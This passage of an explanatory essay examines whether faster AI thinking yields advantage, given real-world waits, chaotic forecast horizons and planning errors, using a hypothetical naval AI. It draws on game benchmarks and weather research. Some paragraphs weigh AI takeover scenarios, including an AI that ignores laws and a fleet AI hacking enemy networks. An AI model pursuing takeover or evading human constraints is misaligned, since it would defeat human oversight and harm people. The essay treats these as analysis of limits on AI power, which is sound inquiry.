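The table, read from bottom to top, shows the effect of faster thinking. The planning agent gained 0.87 from an eightfold speed-up, with most of the gain coming when its speed doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. AgileThinker gained only 0.32, because it had lost much less at low speed. At 8,000 tokens, adding the reactor helped the planner as much as doubling its speed.

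The contingency programs became outdated more slowly than fixed sequences of actions, but they were worse when there was plenty of time. They did well in Freeway, where a short program can search every crossing. In Snake, one program looked only five moves ahead and missed later traps. In Overcooked, an agent holding an onion stood idle when all the pots were full, although it could have put the onion down and served the soup that was ready.

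Wen and colleagues also made the games harder while keeping the time per step at 8,000 tokens. The reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. One game of Snake shows why. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and entered a dead end, and three steps later it could no longer avoid a crash. The planning agent recognised the trap but hit a wall because its plan was based on the snake's position two steps earlier. AgileThinker's reactor used the planner's warning together with the snake's current position, and turned towards safer food.

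AgileThinker still beat either agent alone when its two models had to take turns on the same hardware, so its advantage didn't depend on having twice the computing power. It scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games. The planner, R1, averaged only about 0.01 when its reasoning was cut off to meet the time limit, compared with 0.39 for V3.

Results with a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, are less favourable to AgileThinker. On hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, the purely reactive agent beat AgileThinker in Freeway and Overcooked. At 32,000 tokens per step, the planner alone beat AgileThinker in Snake, 0.74 to 0.57. Combining the planner and the reactive agent seems to help most at medium speeds, where the planner is too slow to act alone but fast enough to usefully guide the reactive agent.

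The games were also very slow by human standards. In a test on a real clock, the agents ran at about 21 tokens per second and the game advanced one step every six minutes. At the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI advertised for Ultrafast, the same amount of reasoning would take about 11 seconds, which is still much slower than the several moves per second at which people play Snake.

### Training a model to watch the clock

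AgileThinker gives the reactor a fixed share of each step, whether the situation is dangerous or quiet. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to decide how long to think. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game.

During training, the games kept moving while the model reasoned, so reasoning too long at the wrong moment lowered its reward. Each new game state went straight into the model's unfinished reasoning, which let it revise its plan partway through when, for example, a car appeared. The games started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up.

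Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested the model on Snake after each addition to see what each part contributed. The table gives the share of the possible reward that the model earned with 200, 100 and 50 tokens per step, on the kinds of task it had trained on and on a new kind.

| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
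|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Plus new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Plus gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving world made the largest difference. Feeding in new observations helped greatly at 200 tokens per step, but little at higher speeds until the gradual speed-up was added. The gradual speed-up was never tested without the other two parts, so the experiment doesn't show its effect alone. On the new task at 50 tokens per step, new observations and the gradual speed-up together added only eight points.

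An analysis of failures on a new Frogger task separates reasoning errors from late moves. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained in an environment that paused while it thought never made a wrong move, but in every game a car hit it while it was still thinking. A model trained to answer within a fixed number of tokens always moved in time, but 75.8% of its games ended in a reasoning error. The model with the full training won 69.3% of its games, lost 19.0% because it acted too late, and lost 11.7% because of reasoning errors.

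AgileThinker did poorly in these tests, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Schneider and colleagues built their version from the small model trained in a waiting world, and gave it at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of the tightest limit that Wen and colleagues used. They also acknowledge a practical drawback of their own method, which is that a trainer can slow down a game but not the physical world. A naval AI would have to learn its timing in a simulator, and that timing might not suit real battles if they moved differently.

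### From grid games to strategy

Pollack defended Tileworld's simplicity as a deliberate choice to give up realism for control. The researchers could change the speed of the world while keeping everything else the same, which historians can't do with naval battles. The games are therefore good evidence that slow planning leaves plans out of date, and that a planner can lose by reconsidering too often or too rarely.

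Results from Freeway, Overcooked and Tileworld are much less informative about an opponent who is trying to win. Cars in Freeway move at constant speeds, the partner in Overcooked picks its tasks at random, and the holes in Tileworld aren't placed to mislead the AI. An enemy who learned that the AI replanned after every alarming report could trigger replanning by sending such reports. Replanning after relevant events is a good rule only if the AI can tell which events are relevant, and a competent enemy would try to make that difficult.

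The scoring also favours quick correction. A Tileworld agent that misses one hole can fill the next, and a Freeway agent that gets hit goes back to the start and tries again. In Snake and Frogger, though, a single mistake can end the game, and the reactive agent died in Snake because it lacked foresight. A naval campaign may have a few decisions where a mistake would be as serious, among hundreds of routine ones. An AI could handle the routine decisions, which resemble Tileworld, by correcting its course every few minutes. For the others, it would need to see far enough ahead before it moved. The hard Freeway and Snake levels don't test whether it could, because a good plan for them runs to a few dozen moves at most.

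## Waiting for the world: delays that faster thinking cannot shorten

An AI can correct its course every few minutes only if it receives feedback that often. In the fleet game, reports take ten minutes to arrive, however fast the AI thinks. The formula for the thinking budget represents this wait as a single number, *w*, but in practice it consists of several delays, some much easier to shorten than others.

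### Five kinds of waiting

Suppose the AI orders a squadron to block the enemy's fuel supply. The order has to reach the ships (communication), and the ships have to sail to the right place (physical action). The enemy doesn't run short of fuel until days after the blockade begins (delayed effects). A drone then has to fly over the port to check whether tankers are still moving (sensing). The AI may also need to see whether the enemy fights or withdraws before planning much further (the opponent's reply).

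The table gives an example of each delay and converts it into subjective time for an AI with *s* = 100.

| Kind of delay | Example | Wall-clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A company notices an intruder in its network | 14 days | 3.8 years |
| Communication | A signal travels from Chicago to New York and back | 8.5 milliseconds | 0.85 seconds |
| Physical action | A fleet sails 1,000 km at 20 knots | 27 hours | 16 weeks |
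| Effect | A human cell divides once | about a day | about 100 days |
| Opponent's reply | EU lawmakers agree on a law at first reading | 17 months | 142 years |

The security firm Mandiant found the median of 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 in the previous period. But criminals took only 29 minutes on average in 2025 to spread from the first computer they entered to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm. An unnoticed intruder doesn't need to wait for the defenders to respond. A slow opponent adds to *w* only if the next useful thought depends on what the opponent does. Otherwise, the opponent's slowness just gives the other side more time.

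Financial markets have very short waits. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* describes how trading firms used microwave links to cut a signal's round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Light in a vacuum would need nearly 8, so there is little left to gain. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studies races in which several firms try to act on the same opportunity. Each share in London's FTSE 100 index has about one such race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A language model running at 750 tokens per second needs 1.3 milliseconds to produce one token, which is long enough for more than a hundred of these races in a row. A trader who wants to use such a model has to run it beforehand to produce a simple rule that faster hardware can apply.

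Biology is much slower. McCarty gives the figure for human cells in *Levers for Biological Progress* and adds that *E. coli* bacteria need about 20 minutes to divide. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week.

The figure for EU laws comes from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) and covers the 2019–2024 parliament. Laws that went to a second reading took 39 months. People presumably spend much of that time consulting and answering one another, so an AI that drafted every possible amendment in the first hour would still have to wait for them.

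### Signals around the Earth

The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away along the surface. A signal there and back travels 40,000 km, which takes at least 0.13 seconds at the speed of light. That is 13 subjective seconds at *s* = 100, and about 37 subjective hours at the millionfold speed in Vinge's story of the locked house. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so a real cable would make it roughly 56 hours. (*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* repeats a joke that traders would next dig a tunnel to avoid the planet's curvature. A tunnel straight through the Earth would cut the wait to a little under 24 subjective hours.)

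A mind that fast could still think about whatever was close to it. But if it queried a sensor or another copy on the far side of the planet, it would have to work for a day and a half without the answer. Copies on different continents would be rather like colonial governors in the age of sail, who had to make most decisions using old news because instructions took months to arrive.

### More cycles or deeper cycles

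If a planning staff thinks for 10 hours, issues its orders, and waits 2 hours for the results before starting again, each cycle takes 12 hours. An AI with speed ratio *s* that does the same thinking has a cycle of 10/*s* + 2 hours. At *s* = 10 that is 3 hours, so the AI completes four times as many cycles as the staff. At *s* = 100 it is 2.1 hours, or 5.7 times as many. Even an infinitely fast AI would still wait 2 hours per cycle, so it could not complete more than six times as many. Amdahl's law also applies here, with the wait in place of the steps that copies can't share.

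The AI can instead keep to the 12-hour rhythm. At *s* = 100, each cycle then has 10 hours of wall-clock time for thinking, which is 1,000 subjective hours. The AI can also choose something in between.

| Cycle length at *s* = 100 | Cycles for each human cycle | Subjective thinking per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 hours | 5.7 | 10 hours |
| 3 hours | 4 | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 3 | 200 hours |
| 6 hours | 2 | 400 hours |
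| 12 hours | 1 | 1,000 hours |

The fastest rhythm seems a poor choice. If the AI slows from a 2.1-hour cycle to a 3-hour one, it completes 30% fewer cycles but can do ten times as much thinking in each. Raising *s* from 100 to 1,000 increases the maximum number of cycles only from 5.7 to 5.97 for each human one, but it increases the thinking time available in a 12-hour cycle from 1,000 subjective hours to 10,000. Once thinking takes up only a small part of the cycle, nearly all further speed has to be used for deeper thinking in each cycle.

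Thinking longer about the same reports is worthwhile only while it still improves the orders. If 100 hours of thought make the plan as good as the reports allow, the AI gains nothing from the other 900 and should switch to the 3-hour cycle to get fresh reports sooner. The longer cycle may be better for irreversible moves, such as entering the mined channel.

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice. They had six versions of the language model Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, play four text adventure games within a fixed wall-clock time. The smaller models responded faster and so could take more actions. The researchers ran the games both without added delay and with a delay of roughly 2, 10 or 50 seconds on every action.

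With no delay, extra actions could make up for weaker ones. In the game Detective, with 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the two larger ones. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models took a similar number of actions, and the largest did best in every game. The three smallest models were fast but did worse than the larger ones at every delay, which roughly fits Vinge's example of the dog. The experiment supports the claim that waiting limits the number of cycles. It is weaker evidence for depth, because the better moves came from a larger network, not from the same network thinking longer.

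Current models are also bad at deciding how long to think. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and three-quarters of the time they normally spent on a problem. GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of one set of mathematics problems before the deadline, and it checked the timer on 8% of them.

### How much today's agents wait

If a system spends a share *f* of its time waiting, even infinitely fast thinking can speed up its work by a factor of at most 1/*f*. In the 12-hour cycle, *f* is one-sixth, so the limit is six. When AI agents wait, it is mostly for tools such as search engines, databases and test programs.

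*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took 16% of the time on tasks with a simulated company database, 19% on general research questions, and 37% on a harder web-browsing test. Even an infinitely fast model could therefore speed up these tasks by at most about 6, 5 and 2.7 times, respectively. For programming, the share depends almost entirely on what the program has to do. In *JS²* (2026), the model's own work took 99.87% of the time on short coding exercises, so a faster model could in principle finish them hundreds of times faster. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools, mainly the agents' own code, took between 54% and 73% of the time, so even an infinitely fast model would have less than doubled the speed.

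These shares rise as models get faster, but some of the waiting comes from inefficient software, which people can fix. OpenAI's earlier flagship models ran at about 65 tokens per second, slow enough to hide the time its servers spent checking and passing on each request. That overhead became the bottleneck when the company prepared a model that ran at nearly 1,000 tokens per second (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*). Engineers made agents up to 40% faster by keeping the connection open between steps and no longer reprocessing the whole conversation each time.

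Guessing ahead recovers some of the wait, as it does in chess, but this gets harder as the agent speeds up. In the programming tasks that *AOSpec* analysed, the 17% of tool calls that lasted at least a second took up 97% of all tool time. A system that guesses the agent's next command can start running it while the agent is still writing it, so it gets less of a head start when the agent writes faster. When writing became 20 times faster, the most that guessing one command ahead could hide fell from 43% to 26%. Guessing five ahead raised that maximum to 65%, but all five guesses were right only 1.2% of the time. *AOSpec* guesses only the slow commands and tries them out in a separate copy of the system, which saved about a third of the total time at the highest speed tested.

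### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to science and society. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and he argues that intelligence works the same way. He says people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else the task needs.

The essay lists five things that limit the benefit. The outside world moves at its own pace, since cells take time to grow, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to be done one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Human constraints, such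 as laws and the rules for clinical trials, also slow things down. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. The pace of the outside world and human constraints mostly make an AI wait, while missing data and chaos would limit it even if it never had to wait.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but guesses that they would speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years into one, yet open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The second speed-up is at least as large as the first, but the two views are consistent if each round of experiments takes a fixed time. One year would then allow only a few rounds, however many experiments ran in parallel, whereas ten years would allow many very large ones. Amodei acknowledges that his figures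 are guesses.

Amodei also expects AI to loosen these limits over time by finding ways around them, such as laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, much faster than usual, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

McCarty's essay, a reply to Amodei, argues that the tools have to improve first. Biologists can't yet predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to try it. Ordinary laboratory problems also take time to find. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group spent six months working out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A robot that followed its instructions exactly would have repeated the failed experiment. But McCarty also thinks people can shorten many of the waits. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, for example,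 divides every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, put more weight on human constraints. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, so that many of the limits on its power are, and should be, outside the AI system. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or courts will change as quickly as AI thinking speeds up. It is a weaker answer to arguments about AI takeover, because a 17-month legislative process delays only those who intend to obey the law. Amodei similarly says that an AI that shared human values would respect such constraints, but one that didn't might ignore them.

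### Getting round the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good enough thinker to spend less time waiting, because it would need fewer experiments or run many at once. A project with an automated laboratory gives some idea of how far this works.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

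Each reaction normally took 20 hours, so testing the mixtures one at a time would have taken about 82 years. Running the experiments in parallel allowed the whole project to be finished in six months.

The evidence on whether GPT-5 needed fewer experiments is mixed. It suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw the paper describing that result, so its reasoning took the place of some experimentation. But it still needed repeated rounds of experiments to find the best combinations. Its results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it that paper, internet access and data-analysis tools. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better thinking.

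The reactions account for little of the six months. If all the mixtures in a round had incubated together for the planned 20 hours, six rounds would have taken only five days. Smith and colleagues give no full breakdown of the rest, but they describe staff reformulating solutions that had formed solid particles and buying extra chemicals that GPT-5 had asked for. When the laboratory was busy, incubations sometimes ran to 30 hours. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) confirms that people still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures.

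The optimists are right that *w* isn't fixed. The last three rounds took two months, about 24 times longer than their 60 hours of incubation. The laboratory could remove much of the difference, but only with more machines and better preparation. A GPT-5 that thought a hundred times faster would have spent most of the extra time waiting for people and robots to finish.

Moving the contest to a faster setting, such as a computer network, can save more time. Criminal hackers often work in two groups, one that breaks into a network and another that exploits it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, so nobody has to wait for a buyer. This reorganisation shortened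 the delay more than a thousandfold without requiring the hackers to think faster.

The AI in the fleet game could try something similar. Its ships need 27 hours to sail 1,000 km, while an intruder in the enemy's computer network may need less than half an hour to spread. If the AI only has to confuse the enemy's orders for a day, it may not need to move any ships, but if it has to hold a strait, it still has to wait for its ships to get there.

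## How far ahead simulation can reach

An AI with *s* = 100 has 16 weeks of subjective time while its ships sail for 27 hours, and it can spend that time simulating what will happen when they arrive. The simulation is useful only while it stays close to what the sea, the weather and the enemy do.

### Rolling a model forward

A simulation starts from a description of the present, called the state. A model calculates the state a short time later, and the computer feeds that state back into the model to calculate the next one. GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to calculate the state six hours from now. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps.

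The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The starting state contains errors, because nobody can measure the wind and temperature everywhere. The model also adds a small error at every step, so even a perfect description of today's weather would eventually lead to a wrong forecast.

In some systems, the errors add up. Suppose the AI is tracking a drifting mine, has its starting position wrong by 1 km, and underestimates the current by 0.1 km an hour. Its forecast is then off by at most 2 km after 10 hours and 11 km after 100 hours, so it can still route ships around the mine days ahead. In a chaotic system, errors multiply. If an error of 1 km doubled every 10 hours, it would be 2 km after 10 hours but 1,024 km after 100.

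### The horizon formula

Let *δ* be the error in the starting state and *λ* the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is *δ*e<sup>*λt*</sup>. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, the limit comes when *δ*e<sup>*λt*</sup> = Δ. Dividing by *δ* and taking logarithms gives

*t* = (1/*λ*) · ln(Δ/*δ*)

If Δ is the typical error of a simple baseline, such as the historical average for that date, then *t* is the prediction horizon, beyond which the forecast is no better than the baseline.

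Suppose the AI knows a storm's position to within 10 km, can tolerate an error of 320 km, and the error doubles every day. The error reaches the limit after five doublings, so the horizon is five days. For a horizon of ten days, the AI would have to locate the storm to within about 300 metres, and for fifteen days, to within about 10 metres. Each extra five days requires measurements 32 times as precise. *Predictability*, a review of the theory by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, calls the horizon's dependence on the initial error *δ* and the tolerance Δ "very weak" and says that the error growth rate *λ* basically determines it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) likewise says that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns.

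The formula doesn't include the speed ratio. An AI that calculates the storm's path in a second has the same five-day horizon as one that takes an hour, if both use the same model and measurements. To forecast further ahead, it needs more or better instruments.

Computation does help a little with the starting error. Forecasters use it to combine scattered observations into the most plausible picture of the whole atmosphere, and a better calculation extracts more information from the same observations. Computation can also shrink the calculation's own errors. Boffetta and colleagues ran a simple chaotic model of convection with different time steps and found that the gap between the runs grew at the same rate as any other small error, by a factor of e in about 1.1 units of the model's time. With their method, a step ten times shorter takes ten times the computation and should leave about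 10,000 times less error, so the error would take about ten time units longer to reach a given size. But shortening the step stops helping once the calculation's error is smaller than the measurement error, which more precise arithmetic can't reduce.

The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* drops this assumption and adds up the time an error spends at each size *x*:

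*t* = ∫ (1/*λ*(*x*)) d(ln *x*), from *x* = *δ* to *x* = Δ

Large errors usually grow more slowly than small ones, so forecasts can reach further ahead than the growth rate of tiny errors would suggest, but extra precision is also less useful. In turbulent air, small whirls change faster than large ones, and the time a whirl takes to change is proportional to its size to the power of two-thirds. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from whirls 500 km across to whirls 1,000 km across. It would then take 3.1 days to spread from 250 to 500 km, 2.0 days from 125 to 250 km, and so on. If the error starts at 62.5 km, the total is 11.4 days. If it starts at an infinitely small size, the total is only 13.5 days, so perfect instruments would add about two days. Meteorologists who call the butterfly effect a hard limit mean this version, in which the forecast horizon stays finite however small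 the initial error is.

### Twelve bounces of pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the top. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the others. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance apart, hit its curved edge at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least the distance between the balls divided by the disk's radius, and reflection doubles that difference. With a radius of 2 cm and 5 cm to travel to the next disk, the balls arrive at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5 times as far apart as they were.

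After 12 bounces, the distance between the balls has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. If it began at the diameter of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, it is now 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. With *λ* = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the formula gives a horizon of 11.9 bounces. Measuring more finely than an atom would not extend the horizon much, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position means a less certain velocity, and the path becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

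A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would give a horizon of just over three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate, down to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people after eight bounces if it could design better cameras or more exact balls and tables. Fast thinking would help with the design, but building the equipment would still take wall-clock time.

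### What computing has bought in weather forecasting

Weather is the chaotic system that people have worked hardest to predict, and forecasters have recorded their errors for decades. Thompson and colleagues also compared the computing power of the US weather agency NOAA with the errors in its temperature forecasts. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of three-day forecasts. That error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew by 48% a year, so each third of a degree took about six years.

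Their fitted trends also show that a seven-day forecast in 2017 was off by about 5.0 degrees, less than a three-day forecast in 1972. Forecasters therefore gained at least four days of useful range in 45 years, or nearly a day per decade.

If the same trends continue, NOAA would need about 15 times as much computing power to make a four-day forecast as accurate as the three-day forecast of 2017, and about 700 times as much for a five-day forecast. A hundredfold increase, the same factor as the fleet AI's speed advantage, would extend the forecast by about a day and a half. These figures extrapolate beyond the data, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

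The fitted trends may also overstate computing's contribution, as the chess figures may, because satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues reply that the causal link between computing and better forecasts doesn't rest on these trends, because NOAA tests whether longer calculations improve its forecasts before it buys new machines.

Weather forecasting takes so much computation partly because a model divides the air into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions multiplies the computation by eight. Forecasters also run the same model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting states to see how far the results spread. These runs don't depend on one another, so a slow system with enough processors can do this kind of parallel thinking as well as a fast one.

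AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures while using orders of magnitude less computation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). They learn from about 40 years of past weather, although an earlier estimate was that this kind of forecasting would require around 10<sup>30</sup> years of it. That is a good reason to be cautious about claims that some forecast is impossible.

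AI weather models achieve this partly by leaving out small-scale detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested an artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stood for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stood for small whirls. A network trained on all the variables at short time steps predicted the slow ones about seven times less accurately than a network trained only on the slow variables at longer steps. In the researchers' explanation, a model that simulates the small scales also picks up their fast-growing errors, while a model trained on coarse data learns only their usual effect on the large scales.

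Huawei's Pangu-Weather, a real weather model, behaved similarly. It comes in versions with different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that advances one hour at a time, and so takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, did so for only 2.0 days. An AI that spent 16 spare subjective weeks simulating every ship, gust and sailor could end up with a worse forecast than if it had simulated only the fuel supply and the main weather systems. But coarse models have trouble with extremes that are missing from their training data, which may be what a commander most needs to know about.

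### Is two weeks the limit?

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting particular weather at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report that found errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later studies changed the limit only modestly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one estimate that cutting today's errors in starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Comparisons between nearly identical simulations gave limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them, and averaging many forecasts gave up to about 23.

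Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting states exist that would allow much longer forecasts. They took 732 GraphCast forecasts from 2020, two for each day, and gradually adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were similar in size to ordinary measurement error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, stayed useful by the standard measure for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the originals until day 33.

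Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the following month's weather. The result is evidence that a good enough starting state would allow a 30-day forecast, but even that is uncertain, because the adjustments may partly have cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so 21% may understate how much the starting states had improved. Still, much of the benefit seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

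A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026), made the 30-day result look weaker. The researchers adjusted the model instead of the starting state to fit each known outcome, which removed 76% of the error over ten days. Adjusting the starting state removed 79%, and adjusting both removed 80%. Because either correction could fit the known weather, a good fit didn't show whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

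Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the new starting states cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day forecasts point to a longer natural limit, because some of the improvement may be overfitting, in which a correction matches one particular month by chance.

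Researchers also disagree about what AI models can reveal about the limit, because these models lack the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, tiny errors grow very rapidly at first, but in GraphCast they double about once a day. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) concludes that future models need better physical constraints. Vonich and Hakim suggested in the earlier study that the models might be right, and that small disturbances affect large weather patterns only weakly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to coarse training data. If so, a 30-day result in such a model would be poor evidence about the real atmosphere.

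For the fleet, the practical limit is much closer than any of these. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' own AI model gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place. Averages can still help a planner, who may know that a strait is stormy on 30% of November days without knowing which days.

### Why looking further ahead can make a plan worse

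Simulating past the point where predictions are reliable can do harm if the planner trusts the result.

Suppose the AI must choose a route for a supply convoy. The coastal route is worth 10 points. An offshore route is worth 8 points, plus another 10 if the convoy meets a friendly tanker. The true chance of that is 10%, so the offshore route is worth 9 points on average and the coastal route is better. But the AI doesn't know the true chance and has to estimate it from records of only two earlier trips. There is a 19% probability that at least one of those trips met a tanker. If one did, the AI would estimate the chance at 50% or more, value the offshore route at 13 points or more, and choose it. A planner that looked only at the first stage and ignored tankers would have chosen correctly.

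Now suppose there are ten offshore routes like this, each with two recorded trips. A fast AI that examines all ten has an 88% chance of finding at least one that misleadingly looks better than the coast, and it will send the convoy there. With 20 recorded trips per route, the probability falls to about 36%. Thinking longer about the original two trips per route would not have lowered it.

The shortsighted planner was lucky with the numbers. If tankers really turned up half the time, it would miss a good opportunity. How far ahead a planner should look depends on how much it knows.

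*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proved a general version of this. When a planner estimates the effects of its actions from a limited number of observations, it can do better by looking less far ahead than the problem requires, even with unlimited computation. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions, the planner's losses first fell and then rose as it looked further ahead. The best distance increased with more observations.

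They explain that errors can affect a planner's choice in more ways when it looks further ahead. A planner that considers only the immediate reward has one best policy, whatever it believes about later events. If it looks far enough ahead, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, depending on its estimates of what each action leads to. With few observations, it will often pick a policy that fits chance patterns in its data.

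The same thing happens with models that AI systems learn for themselves. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how many steps a planner looked ahead in four simulated control tasks. The best distance was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual setting of 6, although planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. This loss occurred even though the planner corrected itself after every real step, as in receding-horizon control.

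Improving a model's short-term accuracy doesn't always make it better for long-term planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model, and the one with the most accurate next-step predictions was the worst for planning towards a distant goal. The cause is unclear because there were only three versions, and they also differed in how much history they used. Language models also have trouble with longer plans. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model tested gave fewer correct answers when it had to plan the next three actions instead of one. This is partly because three actions offer more chances to make a mistake, so the result shows that errors build up, but not that the agents would have done better by planning less.

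One remedy is to plan further ahead where the model is reliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a system that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each situation and plans less far ahead where they accumulate faster. In its experiments, this made learning significantly more efficient. A naval AI could similarly plan a fuel schedule months ahead but a battle only hours ahead.

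### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI will take over by out-planning humanity. They accept that AI may greatly exceed human ability in engineering, hacking and much of science, but argue that better information processing brings smaller returns as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but has little advantage for a day next month, when both can do no better than the historical average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of forecasts about companies and countries, where many people, each hard to predict, affect one another.

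AI would therefore have a "sweet spot" of tasks whose time horizon is long enough to need skill but short enough to be predictable. Barak and Edelman compare an AI engineer with an AI chief executive. People can check the engineer's bridge before anyone drives over it, but they can't judge the executive's ten-year strategy with confidence until they have carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect the AI engineer to dominate unaided human engineers, but the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one. People with short-term AI tools could then compete effectively with an AI that has long-term plans.

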